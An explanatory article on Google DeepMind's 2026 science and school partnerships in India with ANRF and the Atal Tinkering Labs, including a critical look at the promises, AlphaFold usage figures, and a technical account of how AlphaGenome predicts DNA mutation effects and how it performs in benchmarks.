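# Google DeepMind's 2026 AI partnerships in India for science and schools

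## The partners and Google's work in India before February 2026

On 18 February 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory, announced a partnership with Indian government bodies and local institutions. *Accelerating discovery in India through AI-powered science and education* (Hassabis, Ibrahim and Kohli, 2026) describes its two main parts. Google would work with the Anusandhan National Research Foundation (ANRF), the public body that funds and steers research in India, to give researchers access to its AI models for science. It would also bring Gemini, its general-purpose AI, into schools through the Atal Tinkering Labs, government-funded workshops where pupils learn electronics, robotics and coding.

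Google DeepMind announced the partnerships in the week of an international AI summit in New Delhi. They were part of its National Partnerships for AI programme, through which it makes agreements with governments to widen access to its systems. Its collaborations with the American and British governments came before the Indian one.

### The Google bodies and some basic terms

Three parts of Google joined the partnership with ANRF. One of them, Google DeepMind, builds the company's most advanced AI models. Google formed it in 2023 by merging its Google Brain team with DeepMind, a London company it had bought in 2014. Its best-known scientific product is AlphaFold, a model that predicts the structure of proteins. According to Hassabis and colleagues, more than 180,000 researchers in India use AlphaFold, which makes India its fourth-largest user.

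Google Research is a separate division, whose scientists work on subjects from algorithms to health care and flood forecasting. Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm, gives grants and lends staff but does not build its own models. Institutions can spend the grants as their projects require. On the day of the Indian announcement, Google (2026) opened a worldwide $30 million Google.org competition for scientific projects that use AI. Winners can receive engineering help and mentoring as well as money.

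Gemini is Google's family of general-purpose AI models, which can work with text, images, sound and computer code. An AI agent is a model set up to do a task in several steps, often using tools such as a search engine or working with other agents. A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. Google gives away the weights of Gemma, a family of smaller models related to Gemini, and in December 2025 it put all 22 Gemma models on AIKosh, the Indian government's platform for open data and models.

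Google does not publish Gemini's weights. Outside developers use the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests over the internet to Google's computers and receive answers. A research laboratory that relies on an API needs the model's owner to keep the service open and affordable, whereas it could keep using a model whose weights it held, whatever the maker later decided.

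A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of what two parties intend to do. It is usually not legally binding, so a party that fails to do what it said is generally not in breach of contract.

### The Anusandhan National Research Foundation

The Parliament of India created ANRF through the *Anusandhan National Research Foundation Act, 2023*, which became law on 12 August 2023 and came into force on 5 February 2024. ANRF replaced the Science and Engineering Research Board, which gave grants under a 2008 law. The bill repealed that law and dissolved the board, according to PRS Legislative Research's summary of *The Anusandhan National Research Foundation Bill, 2023*.

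ANRF has a broader task and a much higher political rank than the old board, which was chaired by a senior civil servant from the science department. The Prime Minister presides over ANRF's governing board, the ministers of science and education are its vice-presidents, and up to five members can come from business. Below it, an executive council under the government's Principal Scientific Adviser considers grant applications and carries out the board's policy. The council includes the top civil servants of ten ministries and departments, from space and atomic energy to agriculture. The governing board first met on 10 September 2024.

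ANRF was intended in large part to bring money from outside the government into research. India spent 0.9% of its gross domestic product on research and development in 2024-25, and the private sector's share of that spending had risen from 30% to 45%, according to Business Standard's *Pvt sector's share in R&D spending rises to 45% from 30%* (2026). The government planned a budget of Rs 50,000 crore (about $6 billion at 2023 exchange rates; a crore is ten million) for ANRF over the five years from 2023 to 2028. Only Rs 14,000 crore, or 28%, was to come from the central government.

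Accounts differ on who would provide the other Rs 36,000 crore. According to BioVoice News' *Private sector to contribute Rs 36,000 Cr*, the science minister, Jitendra Singh, told parliament that it would come from the private sector. The Statesman's *PHDCCI delegation submits recommendation to FinMin on Budget-2025* also lists state-owned companies, philanthropists, foundations and international bodies as expected donors, which matches the wording of the Act. The 72% is therefore the share that should come from outside the central budget, and private companies would supply an unstated part of it.

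ANRF has spent far less than planned, so the five-year figure is a poor guide to how much money has reached laboratories. According to Careers360, a parliamentary committee found that ANRF used none of its Rs 2,000 crore budget in its first two years and had spent 61% of its 2025-26 budget by the time the committee reported.

ANRF is also the custodian of a second, larger fund of Rs 1 lakh crore (one trillion rupees) for research and development in private companies (Lokmat Times, *ANRF approves special Rs 1 lakh crore fund*, 2025). This fund works through loans and investments and is separate from the Rs 50,000 crore from which ANRF makes grants to researchers.

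*ANRF Vision*, a slide presentation by the foundation's chief executive, Kalyanaraman, lists 718 scientists with early-career grants. Established researchers can apply for up to five years of support. Another scheme links seven leading institutions with 45 that have less research capacity, most of them state universities. Kalyanaraman's reason for the scheme is that 95% of Indian students attend state universities and colleges. For larger problems, ANRF funds "missions", in which several institutions work as one team and outside partners may share the cost. The Gates Foundation, ANRF and the government's health research department each put Rs 250 crore into a mission on medical technology.

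One of these missions is on AI for Science and Engineering, and it began before the agreement with Google. In September 2025 ANRF (2025) invited proposals for grants of up to Rs 30 crore (about $3.4 million) over three years, and up to Rs 50 crore in rare cases. Projects could spend up to 70% of their budget on time using graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models. Researchers had to rent that time from a shared service of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, because ANRF would not pay for them to buy chips. The foundation also planned about ten national competitions a year, with prizes and computing time, to attract students and researchers from less prominent universities.

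Google's February 2026 offer to support hackathons, contests and training therefore added to work ANRF already had under way. ANRF did not name Google as a partner in the September call, but wrote that it would add non-governmental organisations later. In a version of the call current in November 2026, ANRF lists Google and the Gates Foundation as partners from outside government, and places Google in the programme for biology and life sciences. ANRF remains the main funder, and government departments share the cost of projects in their own fields.

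Every project the mission funds must produce an open-source model, an open-source dataset or both, under a licence that lets anyone reuse the work without a fee. This rule covers what grantees produce, so a scientist who uses a Google model along the way does not obviously break it. But the mission also aims to make India more self-reliant in science and technology, and proprietary tools controlled by a foreign company fit less easily with that aim.

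ANRF's legal duties largely explain why a funding body would act as broker for such tools. Under section 4 of the Act, it must build up research at universities that have little capacity for it, help set up research infrastructure, take part in international projects and encourage private companies to invest in its activities. An AI model that many laboratories can use is a kind of infrastructure, and universities with little research capacity are the least likely to obtain it alone. ANRF is also well placed to offer such tools because it already deals with the scientists who hold its grants and can attach training or a competition to the offer. For Google, one agreement with a body under the Prime Minister is presumably far simpler than separate ones with hundreds of universities.

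The arrangement probably does little for ANRF's finances. The Act refers to "sums received" from donors, and free use of a model is not a sum of money, so it may not count towards the foundation's Rs 36,000 crore.

### The AI Impact Summit

The 2026 summit in New Delhi, the occasion for the partnerships, was the fourth in a series of global meetings on AI. Britain hosted the first, as the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024 and France the third in Paris in February 2025, according to the table in Sunil Abraham's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*. New Delhi was the first host in the Global South.

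The Indian government planned the summit for 16 to 20 February 2026 at Bharat Mandapam, a convention centre in New Delhi, as the Press Information Bureau's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) set out in January. The accompanying exhibition ran until 21 February. Heads of government were due only from the opening ceremony on 19 February, so some accounts give the summit's dates as 19 and 20 February. Google DeepMind made its announcement on 18 February, the day set aside for a research symposium.

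Science was one of the summit's seven official themes, under which the government included both unequal access to data, computing power and research capacity and the use of AI to speed up discovery. Google's offer to Indian researchers fitted that agenda closely. Google's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) lists the partnership among many other plans, including new fibre-optic routes between India and the United States, a centre for climate technology run with the office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, and training for Indian civil servants.

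At the end of the meeting, 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, adopted the New Delhi Declaration, a non-binding text in favour of wider access to AI. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, judged the week strong on investment but weaker on binding commitments. In her view, the declaration avoided the fact that a few countries and companies hold the computing power, data and expertise needed to build the most advanced models.

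Speakers at the summit disagreed about what other countries should do about this. Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, argued that governments and public institutions need control over what he called "the turn-on and turn-off button", because a foreign supplier could withdraw its service at any moment. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that full self-sufficiency is unrealistic for any country and that countries would do better to adopt American technology and build their own capabilities on top of it. The partnership between Google DeepMind and ANRF is much closer to Kratsios's model, although India also pays for its own shared computing service and open models.

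### What Google had already committed in India

The largest commitment by far was to infrastructure. In October 2025 Google announced that it would invest about $15 billion from 2026 to 2030 in an "AI hub" at Visakhapatnam, a port city in the south-eastern state of Andhra Pradesh (Google, 2025). The plan combines a gigawatt-scale data-centre campus, a landing point for several undersea cables, and new power lines, clean energy and storage. Google's partners are the Indian companies AdaniConneX and Airtel. It was Google's largest investment in India to date, and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, called it the company's largest AI hub outside the United States (Fatimah, 2025). Google broke ground at the site in 2026.

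The campus is a commercial investment that will serve customers in India and abroad, on the same kind of infrastructure that runs Search and YouTube. Google did not reserve a share of it for Indian scientists when it announced the plan. The company also publicised an estimate, from a consultancy it commissioned, that the hub would add at least $15 billion to American gross domestic product over five years. Indian companies made far bigger pledges at the summit. Reliance Industries promised $110 billion over seven years for AI and data infrastructure, and Adani Group promised $100 billion for data centres by 2035.

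On 16 December 2025, Google announced grants to support Indian research at "Lab to Impact", an event in the run-up to the summit. The recipients were Indian institutes, start-ups and non-profits. The sums in Google's *Powering India’s AI Progress* (2025) add up to $15.05 million, about a thousandth of the investment in Visakhapatnam.

| Recipient | Purpose | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Four government-founded AI Centres of Excellence | Research on health, cities, education and farming | $8 million |
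| Wadhwani AI, a non-profit | HealthVaani, an assistant for community health and childcare workers | $2.5 million |
| Wadhwani AI | Garuda, an Indian-language model for farming advice | $2 million |
| Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay | A research hub for Indian language technology | $2 million |
| Ajna Lens and other partners | Health models built on MedGemma, Google's open medical model | $400,000 |
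| Gnani.AI and CoRover.AI, two start-ups | Voice and public-service models built on Gemma | $50,000 each |
| IIT Bombay | A database of diseases and genetic conditions relevant to Indians | $50,000 |

All but $550,000 of this came from Google.org. The table shows what Google announced, not what the recipients have received or achieved. The grants include both ways of supplying a model. The start-ups build on Gemma, whose weights they can download and adapt, while HealthVaani depends on Gemini for its translations and answers.

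Google also had older ties with Indian universities. Its fellowship programme had supported 166 Indian doctoral students by the end of 2025, and the company had paid for research at more than 25 institutions over the previous five years. Nearly all of this support went to institutes, teams or students that Google had chosen. Neither ANRF nor the Atal Tinkering Labs were among the recipients in December.

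## What was announced on 18 February 2026

Demis Hassabis and two other Google DeepMind executives described the Indian partnerships in a blog post. The post covers science and education, with a shorter part on farming and energy. It does not mention a signed agreement or memorandum of understanding, so it appears to be the fullest public record of what the company promised that day. The table lists the main promises and projects.

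| Promise or project | Indian partner | Number attached | Deadline | Status on 18 February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to AlphaGenome, Co-Scientist and Earth AI | ANRF | *Not stated* | *Not stated* | New |
| Support for hackathons and contests | ANRF | *Not stated* | *Not stated* | New |
| Training and mentorship | ANRF | *Not stated* | *Not stated* | New |
| Google.org competition for science projects that use AI | None (open worldwide) | $30 million | *Not stated* | New |
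| Robotics and coding in lessons, Gemini for teachers, an AI assistant for students | Atal Tinkering Labs | More than 10,000 schools and 11 million students in the network | *Not stated* | New |
| Textbooks linked to AI assistants | PM Publishers | 2 million books, over 250 titles, 2,000 schools | *Not stated* | New |
| Work on Indian languages in AI | IIT Bombay | $2 million | *Not stated* | Grant announced in December 2025 |
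| Experience AI, a programme that teaches pupils about AI | *Not stated* | Up to 300,000 students and 8,000 teachers reached | *Not stated* | Under way |
| AI models for farming | Council on Energy, Environment and Water, start-ups, government bodies | *Not stated* | *Not stated* | Under way |
| Weather forecasts for the electricity grid | *Not stated* | Up to 8% better wind-power forecasts in a test | *Not stated* | Under way |

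None of Google's promises has a deadline. The only future date in the post is 2030, the Indian government's target year for reaching 500 gigawatts of renewable power capacity.

The post mentions two sums of money, and neither is new money for India alone. The $30 million competition was worldwide and ended in October 2026 with $36 million for 17 organisations, according to Johnson (2026), in *17 organizations using AI to accelerate scientific breakthroughs*. The $2 million for IIT Bombay dates from December 2025. The post does not mention a Google.org grant to ANRF or to the researchers ANRF funds.

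### The offer to researchers

Google promised to help ANRF by giving researchers access to its AI tools for science, supporting hackathons and community contests, and making training and mentorship possible for students, researchers and people early in their careers. The post says these tools include AlphaGenome, which helps scientists study the effects of mutations in human DNA; AI Co-scientist, a group of AI agents that helps with research; and Earth AI, a collection of models for tasks such as environmental monitoring.

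Google did not say how many researchers would get access, how much they could use the tools, what access would cost, when it would start or how long it would last. Usage limits matter a great deal because the system runs on Google's computers. A small free quota might be enough to show a class how Co-Scientist works but far too little for a laboratory that wants to use it every week.

Hassabis and colleagues also do not specify who qualifies. Their phrase "researchers and engineers in India" could mean scientists who hold ANRF grants, anyone at an Indian university, or company staff as well. They do not explain what ANRF would do, such as choosing the users or running the training, or whether Indian researchers would get anything from Google that scientists in other countries could not already get.

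Google writes in one sentence that it "is providing" access and in the next that researchers "will be able to" use the tools, so even whether access has begun is unclear. It is hard to say what would count as breaking such a vague promise, since Google would have kept it as written whether ten laboratories or ten thousand used AlphaGenome.

### New promises and older work

The new promises for schools include more figures than those for science. The figures of 10,000 schools and 11 million students describe the whole network of Atal Tinkering Labs, but Google did not say how many of those schools would receive its tools.

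The two million textbooks are a target for the project with PM Publishers, an Indian schoolbook company. Two million must be the number of printed copies, because the company's list for the project has only a little over 250 titles, an average of about 8,000 copies each. Pupils scan a code in a book to open a version of Gemini that answers questions about that book, so Google presumably needs a few hundred different assistants, one for each title.

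Hassabis and colleagues acknowledged that their work on farming and energy had begun earlier. The Council on Energy, Environment and Water, an Indian research institute, was among the organisations already using Google's farm models through an API. Google had also recently announced that it was working with Open Climate Fix, a British non-profit, to use its WeatherNext forecasting models in running India's electricity grid. In a test, wind power forecasts improved by up to 8%, though the post does not give an average.

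Experience AI also predated the February announcement. Google DeepMind developed the programme with the Raspberry Pi Foundation, a British educational charity, and it had already reached up to 300,000 Indian students. The figures in the post that come closest to results therefore belong to projects that did not involve ANRF or the Tinkering Labs, though readers could easily credit them to the new partnerships.

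The language hub at IIT Bombay was only partly new, because Google.org's $2 million from December was a "founding contribution" to it. According to Google, the hub is a memorial to Pushpak Bhattacharyya, a professor who pioneered language technology for Indian languages, trained many of the field's researchers and was a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind. The hub is meant to make sure that AI works for India's many languages as the technology spreads.

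In February Google added a promise to help bring India's linguistic diversity into AI, but it did not announce more money, list the languages or describe what it would build. It placed the hub among its education projects. The hub is relevant to schools because an assistant that works well only in English would be of little use to many Indian pupils. However, the hub's task is much wider than schools, and Google did not say in the post that the hub's research would go into the assistant for the Tinkering Labs.

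### AlphaFold's use in India

Google's main evidence that Indian scientists would take up its new tools was their use of an older tool, AlphaFold. AlphaFold uses a protein's amino acid sequence to predict its three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding a single shape by experiment often took a year or more. Since 2021, Google DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), a public research institute near Cambridge, have offered AlphaFold's predictions in a free database. It now covers more than 200 million proteins, so a biologist can look one up without running the model.

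The 180,000 Indian users are the fourth-largest national group by Google DeepMind's count. *AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025) puts the worldwide total at over three million researchers in more than 190 countries, including over a million people in low- and middle-income countries, so India would have about 6% of all users. That is a large community of scientists, but India has more than a sixth of the world's people, and a ranking by number of users favours populous countries.

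How Google DeepMind arrived at 180,000 is unknown, and counting the users of a free website is difficult. In the same month that the company wrote of three million researchers, *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025), a paper co-written by Google DeepMind employees, reported 4,501,953 "total users" of the database's website. The paper's total is as much as 50% higher than the company's, and neither source explains its method.

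The usual problem with counting users by IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet, is that one person can be counted many times. People visit from a laptop, a phone and an office computer, and their IP addresses change over time. Frontier Economics tried to correct for this in *Open data* (2026), a study commissioned by EMBL-EBI. In 2024 EMBL-EBI's roughly 30 databases and tools had visits from 41 million IP addresses. The consultants started from an earlier finding that there are about 80 addresses for every visitor, then made small adjustments for people who share an address, download data by other routes or work partly from home. This gave an estimate of around 520,000 users a year.

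Three million AlphaFold users is high compared with that estimate. Even if EMBL-EBI's services had 520,000 entirely new users every year, they would have had only a little over two million in total between the opening of the AlphaFold database in July 2021 and November 2025. However, Frontier Economics calls its estimate a lower bound and writes that a newer study of IP addresses could justify doubling it. AlphaFold's data are also available from Google's own cloud service. Google DeepMind's total is therefore possible, but it probably includes many people more than once, and the Indian figure may well do so too.

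India's fourth-place ranking is more reliable than the 180,000 figure, because the same counting method would inflate other countries' totals too, though perhaps not equally.

Even a perfect count of users would not show how they used AlphaFold. A student who looked up one protein for an essay and a laboratory that has relied on the predictions for four years each count as one user. The gap between light and heavy use seems very large. Google DeepMind counts users in the thousands on its AlphaFold Server, where scientists can request new predictions instead of looking up stored ones.

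Publications are a better sign of serious use, but Google has released few figures for India. Google's *Here’s how researchers in Asia-Pacific are using AlphaFold* reports over 13,000 papers from the region that cite the model, but gives no breakdown by country. Its five examples of discoveries come from Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Japan. The effect on research is even harder to measure. An outside analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, quoted by Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, linked the use of AlphaFold 2 to an increase of over 40% in researchers' submissions of new experimental protein structures. That finding concerns researchers in general, and laboratories that adopt a new tool early may differ from others in many ways.

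Some evidence suggests that easy access widens the use of a model. Frontier Economics compared papers that mention the AlphaFold database with papers that cite only the AlphaFold 2 model, which takes computing power and some expertise to run. It used a diversity measure that counts how many research topics a set of papers effectively covers, which gave 327 for the database papers and 258 for the model papers. The consultants warn that this comparison cannot prove that the database caused the difference, but the result fits the idea that more kinds of scientist will use a tool if somebody else has done the computing.

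Magaña, Gopalasingam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards globally equitable bioinformatics adoption* that access alone has not been enough in poorer countries. They draw on published research and discussions at a meeting of AlphaFold teachers. Their co-authors include Google DeepMind staff and scientists in Hyderabad, Bangalore and New Delhi. Google DeepMind's analysis of citations found that researchers in low- and middle-income countries remain under-represented among users of advanced biological software, even when it is free. The obstacles include a lack of computers, slow internet, unreliable electricity and too few people who can teach the methods.

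Their article argues for a policy and does not measure the effect of one, but it bears directly on the offer to ANRF. Magaña and colleagues write that one-off workshops rarely produce lasting expertise, while mentoring over a longer period does. By that standard, Google's promised training and mentorship may be worth more than its hackathons and contests, and perhaps as much as access to the models. That depends on how long the mentoring lasts and how many people it reaches, which Google did not say.

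### The Indian response and the first press reports

The post doesn't quote ANRF or any Indian minister, and statements by either about the partnership are hard to find from that week. In December, the education minister, Dharmendra Pradhan, had welcomed Google's earlier grants. He said in The Free Press Journal's *Google Announces $8 Million Funding For Four AI Centres Of Excellence* that building a competitive AI ecosystem takes long-term partnerships with industry as well as public investment, and he mentioned the money for the IIT Bombay hub. But those grants went to named institutes for named purposes, so his remarks don't show what the government expected from the ANRF partnership two months later.

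Google's announcements competed for attention with those of other companies that week. OpenAI announced partnerships with the Indian conglomerate Tata Group and with leading universities, and the chip maker Nvidia presented its work with Indian companies. Axios (2026) described the summit as a place where governments now make deals with large AI companies, most of them American. Google also had several announcements of its own, and *Google deepens India strategy with subsea cable, DeepMind science partnerships* (Padmanabhan, 2026) put the new cable routes first.

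Some reports contained errors. The Mainstream's *Google DeepMind partners ANRF to expand AI science access in India* calls all three tools large language models, the kind of AI that works mainly with text. That is wrong for AlphaGenome, which works on DNA sequences, and misleading for Earth AI, which includes models for satellite images. The subheading of *Google DeepMind partners with ANRF to expand AI research, education access* (Ammad, 2026) describes the $30 million competition as part of a "Google-ANRF initiative", but ANRF had no stated role in it, and none of the money was reserved for Indian applicants.

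The largest exaggeration was about schools. *Google DeepMind Partners India to Bring AI Tools to 10,000 Schools* (2026), from the Indian stockbroking firm Angel One, says generative AI tools are going into more than 10,000 schools and reaching about 11 million students. Ammad promises "support for 11 million students" in the subheading, but the article itself is more careful and gives the number as the size of the Tinkering Lab network.

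Google had said only that it would help build an assistant for students with a network of that size, not that it would give the assistant to every student in it. But Google made the mistake easy by writing in its summary of the summit of "powering innovation hubs with GenAI assistants", as if the assistants already existed. It launched its first assistant for the labs, ATL Saathi, in July 2026 (IANS, *Google launches new AI tools, partnerships to support India's AI ecosystem*, 2026), as a pilot for teachers.

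## AlphaGenome: predicting what a DNA mutation does

AlphaGenome is the most specialised of the three tools that Google offered to Indian researchers. It takes a stretch of DNA and predicts how cells will use it. A geneticist can run it on normal and mutated versions of the same stretch to estimate what the mutation changes.

### Non-coding DNA and gene regulation

Human DNA is a sequence of about three billion chemical letters, or bases, which are written A, C, G and T. Only about 2% of it contains the instructions for proteins, the molecules that carry out most of a cell's functions. To make a protein, the cell copies a gene into a related molecule, RNA, and then builds the protein from the RNA's sequence. A mutation in the protein-coding part of the DNA can change the protein itself, and Google DeepMind built an earlier model, AlphaMissense, for mutations of that kind.

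The other 98% is non-coding DNA, and part of it controls which genes a cell uses, when, and how much. This is why a nerve cell and a liver cell with the same DNA can be so different. DNA winds around proteins called histones, forming a packed material called chromatin. A cell can use a gene only where the chromatin is open. Proteins called transcription factors then attach to short patterns of letters, or motifs. Some motifs are in the promoter, at the start of the gene. Others are in enhancers, which may be hundreds of thousands of letters away but come close to the gene when the DNA folds. After copying the gene into RNA, the cell cuts out pieces of the copy and joins the rest, a step called splicing.

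One changed letter can disrupt any of these steps, for example by destroying a motif, creating a new one or moving the place where the cell cuts the RNA. Geneticists call any such difference in DNA a variant, whether or not it does harm. More than 98% of the variants observed in humans are non-coding, according to the *Nature* paper that describes AlphaGenome, *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026). Laboratories cannot test them all, so geneticists need a way to pick out the few that matter.

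### From a million letters to thousands of predictions

AlphaGenome accepts up to 1,048,576 letters of human or mouse DNA at a time and returns 5,930 "tracks" for human DNA or 1,128 for mouse DNA. A track is a row of numbers along the DNA that predicts what one laboratory measurement would show in one type of cell or tissue, such as how much RNA the colon makes from each position. The table groups the human tracks by subject, using counts from *AlphaGenome*, the 2025 preprint by Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues.

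| What the tracks predict | Human tracks | Finest detail |
|---|---|---|
| Gene expression (how much RNA cells make, and where copying starts) | 1,225 | 1 letter |
| Splicing (where cells cut and join RNA, and how often) | 1,472 | 1 letter |
| Open chromatin | 472 | 1 letter |
| Chemical marks on histones, which go with active or silent DNA | 1,116 | 128 letters |
| Attachment of transcription factors | 1,617 | 128 letters |
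| Contacts between distant parts of the DNA | 28 | 2,048 letters |

Earlier models could not combine long sequences with letter-by-letter predictions. SpliceAI, which predicts splicing, works letter by letter but takes in at most 10,000 letters, so it misses distant enhancers. Enformer and Borzoi take in 200,000 to 500,000 letters, but they predict an average for each block of 128 or 32 letters, which blurs small features such as splice sites. Google DeepMind chose a million letters for AlphaGenome because that length covers 465 of 471 enhancer-gene pairs confirmed by experiment.

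The network has three main parts. The encoder uses convolutional layers, which are filters that slide along the DNA and detect short patterns such as motifs, and condenses the sequence step by step into a summary. Transformer layers, which are also used to build language models, then pass information between distant positions, so that a prediction for a gene can include the effect of an enhancer far away. The decoder expands the summary back to single-letter detail.

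A separate output layer for each type of measurement turns the result into tracks. Contacts between parts of the DNA need a two-dimensional map because each prediction concerns a pair of positions. Splice junctions have their own mechanism, which pairs the two ends of each cut. During training, one chip couldn't handle a million letters at full detail, so Google DeepMind split each sequence into eight chunks of about 131,000 letters and let the chips exchange information.

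### Training with teachers and a student

Google DeepMind trained AlphaGenome on measurements from large public projects covering hundreds of human and mouse cell types and tissues. In the first stage, the researchers gave the network stretches of the reference genome, the standard sequence geneticists use for comparison, and adjusted it until its predicted tracks came close to the measured ones. They trained some versions on three quarters of the genome and tested them on the rest. They trained others on the whole genome and used them as "teachers" in the second stage.

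In that stage, called distillation, a single "student" network with the same design learned to reproduce the teachers' predictions. The researchers randomly shifted the DNA sequences, sometimes replaced them with the opposite strand, and added random mutations. Nobody had measured what those mutated sequences do in a cell, so the student could learn about them only from the teachers. When the researchers left out the mutations, the student became worse at predicting the effects of variants, especially whether a variant makes a gene more or less active.

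Distillation also reduces the computing needed to use the model, because one student network replaces a whole group. The student scores a variant in less than a second on an Nvidia H100, a powerful data-centre chip. *AlphaGenome* (Avsec and Latysheva, 2025) reports that training one network before distillation took four hours and half the computing that Enformer had needed.

AlphaGenome's human training sequence was a reference genome, so the model learned how DNA works by comparing different places in the genome rather than by comparing the genomes of different people.

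### How a mutation gets its score

To score a mutation, the model makes one set of predictions for the reference sequence and another for the altered one. A scoring rule then summarises the difference. For gene expression the rule is a log-fold change, as *AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants underlying RHD expression with wet-lab validation* explains:

score = log (predicted RNA with the mutation ÷ predicted RNA without it)

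Suppose the model predicts 80 units of RNA from a gene in the reference sequence and 40 units after a mutation. With a base-2 logarithm, the score is log₂(40/80) = −1. A mutation that doubled the amount of RNA would score +1, and one that didn't change it would score 0.

Avsec and colleagues describe a variant on chromosome 22, where some people have a C in place of an A. The model gave this variant a score of −1.52 for the gene APOL4 in the colon. This is a predicted fall to about 35% of the normal level if the score is a base-2 logarithm, or 22% if it is a natural logarithm. The gene is also less active in tissue samples from people with the C. The researchers then changed each nearby letter in turn in the model's input to see which ones the prediction depended on. The result suggested that the C disrupts a motif that marks a splice site, which leaves the cell with faulty RNA.

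The comparison for open chromatin covers a small window around the variant, while the one for splicing uses the largest difference at any splice site or junction. Each mutation gets thousands of scores, and their pattern can suggest how the mutation acts.

The paper demonstrates this mainly with T-cell acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, a blood cancer. In some patients, mutations in non-coding DNA switch on TAL1, a gene that drives the cancer. One mutation inserts a few letters about 7,500 letters away from the gene. The researchers ran AlphaGenome on it using the model's tracks for an early type of blood cell, the closest match they had to the cell in which the leukaemia begins. The model predicted more of the histone marks that go with active DNA at the site of the mutation, fewer silencing marks near the start of TAL1, and more RNA from the gene. It also predicted that changing single letters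 within 40 positions of the site would have no effect on TAL1 in the normal sequence, but in the mutated sequence its prediction depended on a new motif for MYB, a transcription factor.

All of this agrees with what other scientists found by experiment in 2014. The cancer mutations also raised predicted TAL1 activity more than random insertions of the same length did, so the prediction depended on more than the presence of an insertion at that spot. But the researchers knew in advance which gene, cell type and mutations to look at. A doctor with an unexplained case knows none of these, and the example does not show how often AlphaGenome would find the answer without that information. The model also identified a second motif near the mutation. Nobody yet knows what this motif does, but a laboratory could investigate it.

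### The benchmarks and the stated limits

Google DeepMind compared AlphaGenome with the strongest outside model on each test. AlphaGenome did better on 22 of 24 tests of predicted tracks, which used parts of the genome left out of training. It matched or beat the outside model on 25 of 26 tests of variants, one more than in the 2025 preprint.

The variant tests compare predictions with effects that scientists have measured or inferred. Several use variants associated with higher or lower gene activity in tissue samples from hundreds of donors. One test measures only how well the model predicts the direction of the change, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AlphaGenome scored 0.80 and Borzoi, the previous best, scored 0.75. The gain is larger in practice. If a researcher keeps only predictions strong enough to be right about direction 90% of the time, AlphaGenome covers 41%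 of the variants and Borzoi covers 19%.

AlphaGenome is much better at predicting whether a mutation raises or lowers a gene's activity than at predicting the size of the change. Across 17,675 variants, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.50, but it fell to 0.10 when the researchers ignored the plus and minus signs and compared only the sizes. Biologists can often trust the predicted direction, but should put little weight on the predicted size.

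AlphaGenome won some tests only narrowly. One used ClinVar, a public database in which laboratories record whether they consider a variant harmful. For non-coding variants and others that leave the protein unchanged, AlphaGenome scored 0.66 out of 1 and Pangolin, a specialised splicing model, scored 0.64. Pangolin won the remaining splicing test, on variants tested in a laboratory, by 0.54 to 0.51. The model page on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, lists a 59% improvement at finding rare variants that disturb splicing, but AlphaGenome's score was still only 0.22. The "25 of 26" figure counts wins over other models and gives little indication of how often AlphaGenome is right. Its clearest advantage may be that one model can handle tasks that otherwise require many specialised ones.

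Avsec and colleagues report that AlphaGenome has trouble with regulatory DNA more than 100,000 letters from a gene, even though its input is ten times longer than that. It predicts overall gene activity well but often misses patterns specific to one tissue. Its training and tests concentrate on genes that code for proteins, and it does not estimate how certain its predictions are. The researchers had not tested it on individual people's complete genomes, which such models are known to handle poorly. Diseases such as diabetes also depend on development, environment and many genes acting together, which AlphaGenome does not predict. Google DeepMind has not validated the model for any clinical use.

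### Tests by other researchers

Tests from outside Google DeepMind broadly confirm this picture. In *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations*, Shen (2025) used DNA and RNA data from 953 people and 300 genes to test whether the model could tell which people have more RNA from a given gene. Its predictions rose and fell with the measurements in 72% of the combinations of gene and tissue. Enformer's did so in 45%, and in the rest they tended to move in the opposite direction from the measurements.

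That is progress, but much simpler statistical models still did better on average than AlphaGenome, because Shen could train them on data from individuals. For a laboratory that wants to predict gene activity in its own patients, an old method trained on a few hundred local samples may predict it better than the best general model.

Weykopf, Bickmore and colleagues (2026) gave AlphaGenome a harder test in *Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells*. The University of Edinburgh team put short pieces of DNA containing 4,894 variants linked to severe COVID-19 into lung cells and measured how strongly each piece switched on a test gene. Only 29 variants clearly changed the gene's activity. The researchers then checked how many of those 29 AlphaGenome would have found.

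When any strong prediction counted, the model flagged 18 of the 29, but also 64 of 137 variants that sat in active DNA and made no difference. When the researchers kept only the types of track that agreed best with their experiment, AlphaGenome flagged 9 of the 29 and got the direction right for all 9. They picked these tracks after seeing the results, which makes the model look slightly better than it is. The experiment also tests short pieces of DNA outside their normal place in the genome, and a variant may act differently there. Even so, the finding fits the benchmarks. A strong prediction is usually right about direction, but the absence of one is poor evidence that a variant is harmless.

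The value of the million-letter input is less certain. *GUANinE v1.1 reveals complementarity of supervised and genomic language models* reports that two older models, combined and given only 10,000 letters, beat AlphaGenome at sorting ClinVar variants. The researchers tested AlphaGenome only on this task because its API rules forbade runs of more than a million variants. They suspect that much of its strength on the task comes from combining splicing with other measurements. They also found that AlphaGenome's scoring method improved other models.

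In an outside commentary, also titled *AlphaGenome*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) note that the model was trained mainly on data from standard cell lines and healthy tissue, so it may not have learned about changes that occur only in diseased cells, such as tumour cells. They expect that hospitals would need much more validation before using its predictions for individual patients.

### The AlphaGenome Atlas

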